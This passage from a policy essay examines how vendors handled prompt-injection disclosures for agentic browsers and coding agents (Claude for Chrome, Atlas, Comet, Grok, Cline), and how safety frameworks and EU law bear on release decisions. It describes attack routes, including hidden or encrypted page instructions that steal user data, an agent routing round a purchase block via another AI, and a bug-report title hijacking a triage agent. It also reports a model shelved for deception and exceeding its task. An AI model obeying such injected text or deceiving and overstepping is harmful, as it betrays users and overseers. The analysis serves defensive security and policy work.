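Koi had found a mistake, and correcting it took nothing away from customers. Zenity's attack, by contrast, used abilities that Anthropic had given the extension on purpose. Zenity's co-founder, Michael Bargury, makes the same distinction in *PleaseFix* (2026), where he calls the weaknesses of agentic browsers "design choices, not vulnerabilities". CTech reports that of the five companies Zenity told about its findings, some issued fixes while others defended the behaviour as intended. eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Vulnerable to ‘Silent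 Hijacking,’ Security Researchers Warn* reported a similar split over Zenity's earlier research on other AI agents, when OpenAI and Microsoft were among those that issued patches.

A bug-reporting programme checks whether a product behaves as its maker intended, so it is poorly suited to handling objections to the design. Even without a better model, Anthropic could have acted on Zenity's report, for example by restricting the tool that runs code on web pages.

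OpenAI acknowledged Zenity's January 2026 report of attacks on its Atlas browser, but the attacks still worked in August. In one, a comment on X led the browser's agent to send phishing messages to all of the user's WhatsApp contacts. In another, the agent filled an Amazon cart and changed the delivery address to the attacker's. OpenAI had blocked the agent from pressing the final purchase button, so the agent asked Amazon's AI assistant to place the order. SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking* says there was no easy patch, because such a browser is meant to read web content and act across the user's accounts. OpenAI closed Atlas in August as part of its cuts to side projects.

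Zenity told Perplexity on 22 October 2025 that a malicious calendar invitation could make Comet send out local files, according to Particle.news' *Researchers Detail Calendar-Invite Hijacks in Agentic Browsers After Comet Fix*. Perplexity released a fix on 23 January, 93 days later. Zenity bypassed it, and Perplexity released another in February. Zenity's *PleaseFix Vulnerabilities* reports two successful bypasses in total, each of which wrote a file's address in a form that the block didn't cover. Even limits that don't rely on the model therefore need testing by people trying to break them.

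The same attack could reach passwords stored in 1Password, which published an advisory and added protective settings in late January. The report helped 1Password's customers even though the company hadn't built the agent.

### The Grok flaw that outlasted its report

On 3 June 2026 the security company Adversa AI told xAI that a web page could steal data from users of its chatbot Grok. The user only had to ask Grok to summarise the page. The page contained encrypted instructions, which a text-scanning filter can't read, and the means to decrypt them. Grok ran code to decrypt the instructions and then followed them. It sent the attacker the user's name, rough location and subscription level, and everything the user had typed in the conversation.

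Adversa AI's *Zero-click Grok data theft* (2026) says xAI acknowledged Adversa's report but gave no date for a fix, and didn't answer further messages on 4 and 10 August. The attack still worked on 19 August. Adversa published the next day, 78 days after its report, and withheld the exact text. SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026) also reported that Grok was still leaking data at that point.

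xAI had reacted similarly before. Willison, in *Security ProbLLMs in xAI's Grok*, quotes a researcher who answered the company's questions about prompt injection for several weeks, only for it to close every report as "Informational".

Adversa had also used encrypted instructions to make Google's Gemini produce forbidden content. It didn't tell Google, whose disclosure programme excludes jailbreaks. The method's success rate against Gemini still fell sharply over the summer, and Adversa couldn't tell whether new filters or new models were responsible. The reported flaw, by contrast, stayed open. Two cases can't establish a rule, but a vendor's general work on its models may sometimes improve security more than any single report.

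### What happened at Cline, and in what order

Cline is an open-source coding agent with more than five million installs. On 21 December 2025 its developers set up a second AI agent to sort the bug reports that anyone can file on GitHub and allowed it to run commands. The security researcher Adnan Khan found that instructions in a bug report's title could make this agent run an attacker's code. The attacker could then steal the credentials for publishing new versions of Cline and send malware to every developer whose copy updated automatically.

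According to *Clinejection* (adnanthekhan, 2026), Khan reported the vulnerability privately on 1 January, through GitHub and by email. He tried again on 8 January, wrote to Cline's chief executive on 18 January, and made a last attempt on 7 February, which got him a ticket number. He published on 9 February, 39 days after his first report. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) confirms that nobody had dealt with the report until then, and says the company removed the vulnerable agent within 30 minutes of publication.

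Cline then replaced its publishing credentials but deleted the wrong one for npm, a service that distributes software packages. On 10 February someone wrote to Khan anonymously, claiming to hold credentials that still worked. He told Cline, which replied the next day that it had revoked everything. On 17 February somebody used the npm credential that still worked to publish an altered version of Cline's command-line tool, which also installed OpenClaw, another AI agent. The altered version was available for eight hours. Developers downloaded it roughly 4,000 times, according to Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems*.

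The damage was small because OpenClaw is legitimate software and the altered package didn't start its background service. A researcher at Endor Labs, quoted by The Hacker News (2026), rated the overall impact as low.

The credential used in the attack on Cline was probably stolen before Khan published his disclosure, while Cline was ignoring his report. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) says that an unknown actor exploited "the same flaw" eight days after the disclosure, which implies that Khan's article helped the attacker, but the flaw was gone by then. The credential had to be stolen while the vulnerable agent was still running, and the agent ran for at most half an hour after publication. Khan had also noticed suspicious failures in Cline's release process between 31 January and 3 February, before he published.

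However, earlier publications may have helped the intruder. The suspicious failures showed signs of Cacheract, a tool that Khan had released to demonstrate one step of such attacks. Another security company had already described the type of misconfiguration that Cline had. The intruder may not have been a criminal. Bargury and Raptor (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, examined the intruder's GitHub activity and found it consistent with a security research demonstration.

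### How long a researcher should wait

If Khan had followed the customary 90-day deadline, he would have published on 1 April. The 60-day deadline that Project Zero will adopt in 2027 would have expired on 2 March, and the 30-day deadline it plans for 2028 would have expired on 31 January, the day the suspicious failures began. A shorter wait would have been better at Cline because the company could switch off the vulnerable agent without taking anything away from its customers, and it did so as soon as it took notice.

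Coding tools often allow this kind of repair. eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026* (2026) describes critical flaws in coding agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI that an attacker could exploit with a single malicious bug report, much like the flaw at Cline. All three companies released mitigations, but customers with similar default settings could still be at risk.

A disclosure deadline is less effective when the vulnerability is in the product's main function. OpenAI couldn't have switched off Atlas's ability to read pages and act on them without withdrawing the agent. Publication after 30 or 90 days would then warn users about a flaw that no update would remove. Users could stop using the agent with their accounts, but attackers would also learn about a method that might work for months.

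How much disclosure helps attackers is uncertain. The attempts Google found in its survey of the web were crude, which suggests that criminals don't copy published attacks quickly. Withholding an attack's exact wording, as Adversa did, protects users less than it would with an ordinary software exploit, because attackers who know the idea can write their own version in plain language.

For a disclosure deadline to work, somebody also has to read the report. Cline has since promised to set response times and monitor its security inbox. A startup can do both before it gives an AI agent access to its release process.

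### When developers publish their own flaws

Some companies disclose flaws in their own products. Microsoft (2026) described how a web page could take over a computer through AutoGen Studio, its research prototype for building agents. The attack no longer worked on current versions, and Microsoft explained it so that people could recognise the pattern in other software. Conventional security notices like this one follow a repair, but AI companies also disclose weaknesses they haven't repaired, through attack rates in system cards, warnings at launch and lists of known issues.

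One view is that publishing attack rates lets customers judge the product, as Willison did with the rate for Anthropic's Chrome pilot. A company's security department can use the rate when deciding whether to enable the agent for employees. The developer also has a reason to report a lower rate next time.

Publishing rewards the safer product only if competitors publish too, though. A developer that publishes nothing avoids headlines like VentureBeat's about Anthropic's browser agent, and a buyer who reacts to those headlines may choose a product whose unpublished rate is worse.

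Customers also show little sign of responding to bad news about security. Anthropic's extension gained millions of users in the months after LayerX's findings became public, though it might have grown faster without them.

The less generous view is that companies issue warnings when they should delay the release. Claude for Chrome labels one setting "HIGH RISK" and warns users that it could endanger their data, but still lets them choose it. Roesner and Kohlbrenner cite older studies showing that people don't reliably notice or act on security warnings. A warning may therefore be more effective at shielding the company from complaints than at preventing theft from users.

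This criticism applies more to lists of known issues than to attack rates. People can compare a published attack rate with the next one, and Anthropic has kept publishing results from harder tests that made its models look worse. An entry on a list can stay there indefinitely, and Google even used its Antigravity list to reject a report of a more serious flaw. Adding a repair date to each entry, or a promise to disable the feature if the developer misses that date, would keep some pressure on the developer.

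### Has a disclosure ever moved a launch?

Microsoft postponed Recall after researchers showed what malware could do with it, but no developer of an agentic browser or coding agent is known to have postponed a launch over a published prompt injection flaw. Perplexity made Comet free six weeks after Brave's first article. Anthropic opened Cowork to a cheaper plan two days after PromptArmor showed how to steal files from it, and made its Chrome extension generally available the same month Zenity published its findings. OpenAI reportedly delayed Operator because of concerns inside the company.

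*Prompt injections in agentic browsers*, a page on the website of Brave's privacy and security lead, Shivan Kaul Sahib, says that OpenAI implemented several of Brave's recommendations in Atlas, but doesn't specify which. Brave had advised browser makers to ask the user before sensitive actions, but OpenAI's Operator already did that in January 2025, months before Brave published anything about Comet. Brave had also recommended separating agentic browsing from ordinary browsing, which Atlas's logged-out mode partly does. OpenAI may have taken that idea from Brave or arrived at it alone. The influence of Brave's recommendations on its own product is easier to see, since the agent it released in December 2025 ran in a separate profile.

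Timing may explain why Recall was different. Microsoft announced it four weeks before the computers went on sale, and researchers got it running and attacked it before most customers could use it. Brave could test Comet only once people were using it, and OpenAI announced Atlas on the day it became available. After release, a disclosure can lead to a patch or a withdrawal, but it can't delay the launch. A developer that wanted outside findings to affect the launch could give researchers the finished agent several weeks early and let them publish before the release date.

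## Competition, company rules and law

Giving researchers several weeks to test a finished agent delays its launch by the same amount, and a rival can use that time to sign up customers. Perplexity, OpenAI and Anthropic all launched browser agents or widened access to them in the last three months of 2025. The timing doesn't prove that any of these companies hurried because of the others, but Anthropic mentioned rivals' agents when it explained why it was starting its pilot.

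### What a company loses by waiting

Suppose launching a month early would earn a company $20 million and raise the chance of a serious breach by five percentage points. If a breach would cost the company $100 million in refunds, lawsuits and lost customers, the company's expected cost rises by $5 million, so it launches. But if the breach would also cost users and other people $500 million they could never recover, the total expected cost rises by $30 million. The launch then does more harm than good unless users gain more than $10 million from having the product early.

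Buyers could change the company's decision by refusing the early product, which would shrink the $20 million. Courts and regulators could change it by making the company pay for more of the damage.

Some developers also argue that waiting may not protect anyone. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary rulebook for catastrophic risks, warns that if one developer pauses while others carry on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its commitment to pause the training of powerful models if it could no longer control them, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*.

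This argument is weaker for prompt injection than for catastrophic risks. A rival's model that helps people build weapons endangers a careful company's customers as much as everyone else. But if a rival releases an agent that is easy to hijack, most of the victims will be the rival's own customers and the people named in their files, so someone who waits for the careful company's agent is safer in the meantime.

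A delay can still create more victims than it prevents if too many would-be customers go to a rival. If the rival's agent is eight times as easy to hijack, which is the ratio between the 11.2% and 1.4% attack success rates that Anthropic reported in 2025, and attackers target both products equally, the threshold is one in eight customers. OpenAI could have defended the launch of Atlas this way, but it would have had to show that Atlas was safer than Comet, and it published no attack success rate.

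### Buyers who refuse

In December 2025, analysts at Gartner, a firm that advises large companies on technology, wrote that security chiefs "must block all AI browsers in the foreseeable future", according to TechNewsWorld's *Gartner Recommends Avoiding AI Browsers*. Infosecurity Magazine's *Gartner Calls For Pause on AI Browser Use* lists indirect prompt injection among the reasons. Gartner also worried about problems that fixing prompt injection would not solve, such as the browsers' AI agents making expensive mistakes when buying things for a company, handing over passwords on phishing sites, and completing employees' security training for them.

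Security Boulevard's *Gartner's AI Browser Ban* (2025) calls a blanket ban on AI browsers futile because they have already spread throughout large companies. This is a reasonable argument against expecting too much from a ban, since an employer can block an extension on the computers it manages but not on an employee's own laptop. A partial ban could still keep agents away from the systems where a hijacking would do the most damage.

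Gartner's advice is the best evidence that buyers might refuse these products, but it doesn't show how many companies followed it. Anthropic's extension still grew to 12 million users by the following July. Business customers may have had more influence on default settings. Anthropic left its extension off by default on Enterprise plans, but OpenAI later turned Dots on by default for the same kind of customer.

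It is also hard to show that a breach would hurt a developer more than a delay. No maker of an agentic browser is known to have lost many customers over prompt injection. If victims can't trace a theft to their agent, the developer may bear none of the losses, however large they are.

### OpenAI's two Astra decisions

OpenAI held back models in 2026, when it had plenty of competition. On 7 August it announced that it couldn't rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it was developing. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that a model is critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on them when given only a broad goal. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements, and a White House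 official told Axios that the company planned to delay the release.

Another unreleased OpenAI model had recently broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In response to both events, OpenAI stopped one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored.

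By 1 September OpenAI had concluded that Astra did meet the critical threshold (*Path to Astra*, 2026). It released the model as GPT-6 Astra two days later, 27 days after the first announcement, with its most powerful cyber tools restricted. OpenAI warned that the new safeguards might wrongly flag customers' legitimate work as misuse and interrupt it, including tasks unrelated to security, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

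The second decision came on 28 September, when OpenAI confirmed that it wouldn't release GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. The model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it had shown high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond its assigned task without checking back. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the model had been expected to be a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially in handling tasks without human help.

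OpenAI probably gave up less by holding back GPT-6.1 than it would have by holding back Atlas. It had released GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more GPT-6 models the week before, so its customers already had new models to use. When Atlas launched in October 2025, OpenAI had no other agentic browser to offer.

Astra was delayed because of what it might do for a malicious user or on its own initiative, and GPT-6.1 was delayed because of how it behaved in OpenAI's own tests. Neither decision was about outsiders hijacking a product, but press coverage made this easy to miss. The headline of Beaumont (2026), *OpenAI delays release of latest artificial intelligence model over security concerns*, could equally describe a delay over prompt injection.

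OpenAI considered prompt injection before releasing GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes the model as "significantly more robust to prompt injections" than its predecessor, but doesn't give an attack success rate or a level of robustness the model had to reach. Some of the new safeguards should still help. For example, OpenAI now monitors Astra for unauthorised actions whenever customers let it use tools, which might catch actions caused by prompt injection as well as those the model takes on its own.

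### Safety frameworks without a threshold for prompt injection

The August delay followed from a written rule. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists the capabilities that worry the company most and sets the levels at which it must add safeguards before a release or during development. Anthropic and Google have similar documents; Google's latest is Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). None of the capability thresholds in these documents concerns how easily an outsider can hijack a product.

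| Framework | Risks with thresholds | If competitors are less careful |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI that improves itself | OpenAI may lower its safeguards if this adds little risk, it says so publicly, and it remains more protective than the competitor |
| Anthropic | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems, automated research | Anthropic keeps to its own plans but doesn't promise to follow its stricter advice for the whole industry |
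| Google DeepMind | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, manipulation, automated AI research and misaligned AI | Google may judge that its own release adds little risk if similar models are already public with few safeguards |

Prompt injection is missing from these documents partly because they deal with disasters. OpenAI counts harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars, so a stolen inbox falls far below the threshold. Under its framework, Google considers a model acceptable to deploy if it reaches none of the framework's capability levels, and it leaves other risks to its other safety practices.

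OpenAI's framework also attributes danger to either malicious users or misaligned models, and indirect prompt injection fits neither description well. The user is the victim, and the model may be following instructions as well as it can. An appendix mentions a model that causes severe harm after "subversion by an adversary". It suggests safeguards including sandboxes and limits on internet access and credentials, the same containment measures that security researchers want for browser agents. But the framework requires safeguards only for models that reach one of its capability thresholds.

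OpenAI wrote a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. It has a much lower threshold, covering risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. If one message hijacked every copy of an agent with 12 million users, losses would reach $1 billion if each user lost about $83. That isn't very likely, but it is possible because the copies share a model. The framework's risk levels measure other things, such as whether a model can build weapons or evade human control.

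Before release, Anthropic and OpenAI already measure how often prompt injection attacks succeed, so a company could add a threshold without inventing a new test. They lack a rule that ties a launch to the result, and someone would have to enforce it. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, safety advisers make recommendations, but the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision, which the board may reverse.

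### The Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation 2024/2847, comes much closer to setting a release threshold. It covers software and hardware that connects to a device or network. Under Annex I, manufacturers may put such products on the market only "without known exploitable vulnerabilities". An exploitable vulnerability is one that an adversary could effectively use under practical operating conditions.

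The Act covers most of these products, because browsers, extensions and coding tools are software that people install. The model usually runs on the developer's servers, but the Act also covers remote processing that the manufacturer is responsible for and that the product needs in order to work. It would probably not cover an agent that people use only through a website.

Taken literally, the rule could keep every agent with account access off the European market, because developers know about prompt injection and researchers have exploited it many times under practical conditions. But Annex I applies the rule "where applicable" and on the basis of the manufacturer's risk assessment, and its general standard is an "appropriate" level of security given the risks. A developer could argue that a known vulnerability means a specific route of attack, such as a flaw in Cowork's upload checks,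 and that the model's general weakness to prompt injection is a risk to reduce rather than a bar to release.

The second reading seems more likely to prevail, since the first would ban a whole class of products that the Act never mentions. Even under the second reading, Anthropic would have had trouble releasing Cowork with an upload route that a researcher had reported eleven weeks earlier. A public list of known issues, like the one Google kept for Antigravity, would be good evidence of what the manufacturer knew.

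Other parts of Annex I require secure default settings, a limited attack surface and measures that reduce the damage from an incident. These requirements favour containment, and a developer can meet them without fixing the model itself. They would also make it harder to justify a coding agent that by default decides for itself which commands are safe to run.

The Act could require the outside assessment that Recall and Operator lacked. It classes browsers as "important" products, so a browser maker that doesn't fully apply the relevant European standards needs an independent assessment before selling its browser. An extension such as Claude in Chrome isn't itself a browser, so its developer could probably assess its own work.

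Manufacturers must meet the requirements in Annex I from 11 December 2027. Products on the market by then are exempt until someone substantially modifies them. A violation can cost a company up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The reporting duties began earlier, on 11 September 2026, and also cover older products. When a manufacturer learns that a malicious actor has exploited a vulnerability in its product, it must warn the authorities within 24 hours and give them more detail within 72 hours. It must also inform the affected users. These reports could gradually improve the limited record of harm, although manufacturers can report only the attacks they notice, and a researcher's demonstration doesn't trigger the duty to report.

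The Act allows some staged releases. A developer may offer unfinished software that doesn't comply, but only for as long as testing requires, and with a visible notice that it doesn't comply and is available only for testing. Anthropic's initial release to 1,000 volunteers would fit that exception fairly well, but a beta that millions of paying subscribers use for their work would not.

### What the AI Act adds

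Article 15 is the part of the EU's AI Act that comes closest to addressing prompt injection. It requires protection against "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", but only for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. A general browser agent isn't high-risk just because it can open a bank's website. A company that built a recruitment tool on the same agent could be subject to Article 15, and would then have to consider instructions hidden in an applicant's CV.

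The Act also has rules for developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the European Commission has been able to enforce with fines since August 2026. Article 55 requires adequate cybersecurity for the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on. This mainly protects the model from theft and tampering, and a developer with secure servers could still sell an agent that forwards customers' email to outsiders.

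The same article requires developers to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework partly to describe how it does so. In the framework, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risks exceed acceptable levels. That promise is unlikely to delay the release of a browser agent, because none of the framework's risk levels measures prompt injection.

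### Advice from British and American agencies

British and American authorities have mostly offered advice. In 2023 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published *Guidelines for secure AI system development* with partners in other countries. The guidelines advise developers to release an AI system only after effective security testing, and to tell users clearly about its known limitations. They set no test that a product has to pass, so nearly every company in this debate could claim to have done both.

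In 2025, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned that an LLM may be the wrong choice for a system that can't tolerate the risk of prompt injection that remains after safeguards are added. The warning gives a bank or a hospital a good reason to refuse an AI agent, but it doesn't stop anyone from selling one.

Developers can easily underestimate a product's vulnerability if they test it with weak attacks or try each attack too few times. In January 2025 the US AI Safety Institute described tests of an agent that ran on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest existing attack worked 11% of the time, and a new one that testers wrote for the exercise worked 81% of the time. In a separate test, repeating attacks 25 times raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%. If a regulator made launches depend on a fixed set of old attacks, it would therefore approve products that a moderately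 determined attacker could hijack.

The US government may take a larger role in evaluating models before release. In August 2026 Axios reported that the Trump administration was developing a process for this and had briefed some companies on it. The companies still didn't know how long a review would take or who would carry it out. The process focused on risks to the nation, so it might not cover a flaw that lets strangers read people's email.

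### Could developers agree to wait?

Companies that fear losing customers if they delay a release alone could all agree to wait, but such an agreement may be illegal. On 18 September 2026 chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an unlawful agreement among competitors, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety. OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work needn't wait for a waiver.

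The suit is about the pace of AI development in general, and the plaintiffs will have to prove that the companies made an agreement. Executives who separately say in public that they favour caution haven't necessarily made one. A joint promise to keep browser agents off the market until they passed a security test would be easier to challenge in court, because the agreement would be in writing and would deprive customers of a product.

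An agreement between AI companies to delay releases might be illegal even if its purpose is to improve security. In 1978 the US Supreme Court heard the case of an engineers' society that had barred its members from competing on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings, but the Court ruled that a trade group can't defend a restriction by arguing that competition itself is bad for safety. The argument that competition would make AI companies release products too early seems similar.

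Shared security standards carry less legal risk when each company can still decide when to release its products. Developers could agree on a common way to measure attack success rates, have an outside laboratory run the test, and publish every result. Buyers could then compare products, which they can't do now. American courts generally weigh the benefits of technical standards against the harm to competition, and they should look favorably on a test that gives customers more information. The risk grows if companies agree not to sell anything that fails, or if large companies write a test that small rivals can't afford to take.

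Anthropic recommends something similar for catastrophic risks. It wants outside bodies to review developers' safety arguments, ideally under government rules that apply to every major developer. It has also published some commitments that take effect only if it is confident that its competitors are doing the same. Conditional commitments are a sensible response to competition, but a plaintiff might call them an invitation to collude.

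Congress could exempt safety agreements from antitrust law, but most of the antitrust experts who answered a question for the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption and preferred guidance from regulators on what companies may discuss. A legal requirement would avoid most of the difficulty, because companies that each obey the same law haven't made an agreement with one another. From December 2027, a developer that delays a European launch to close a known attack route can expect its competitors to face the same rule.
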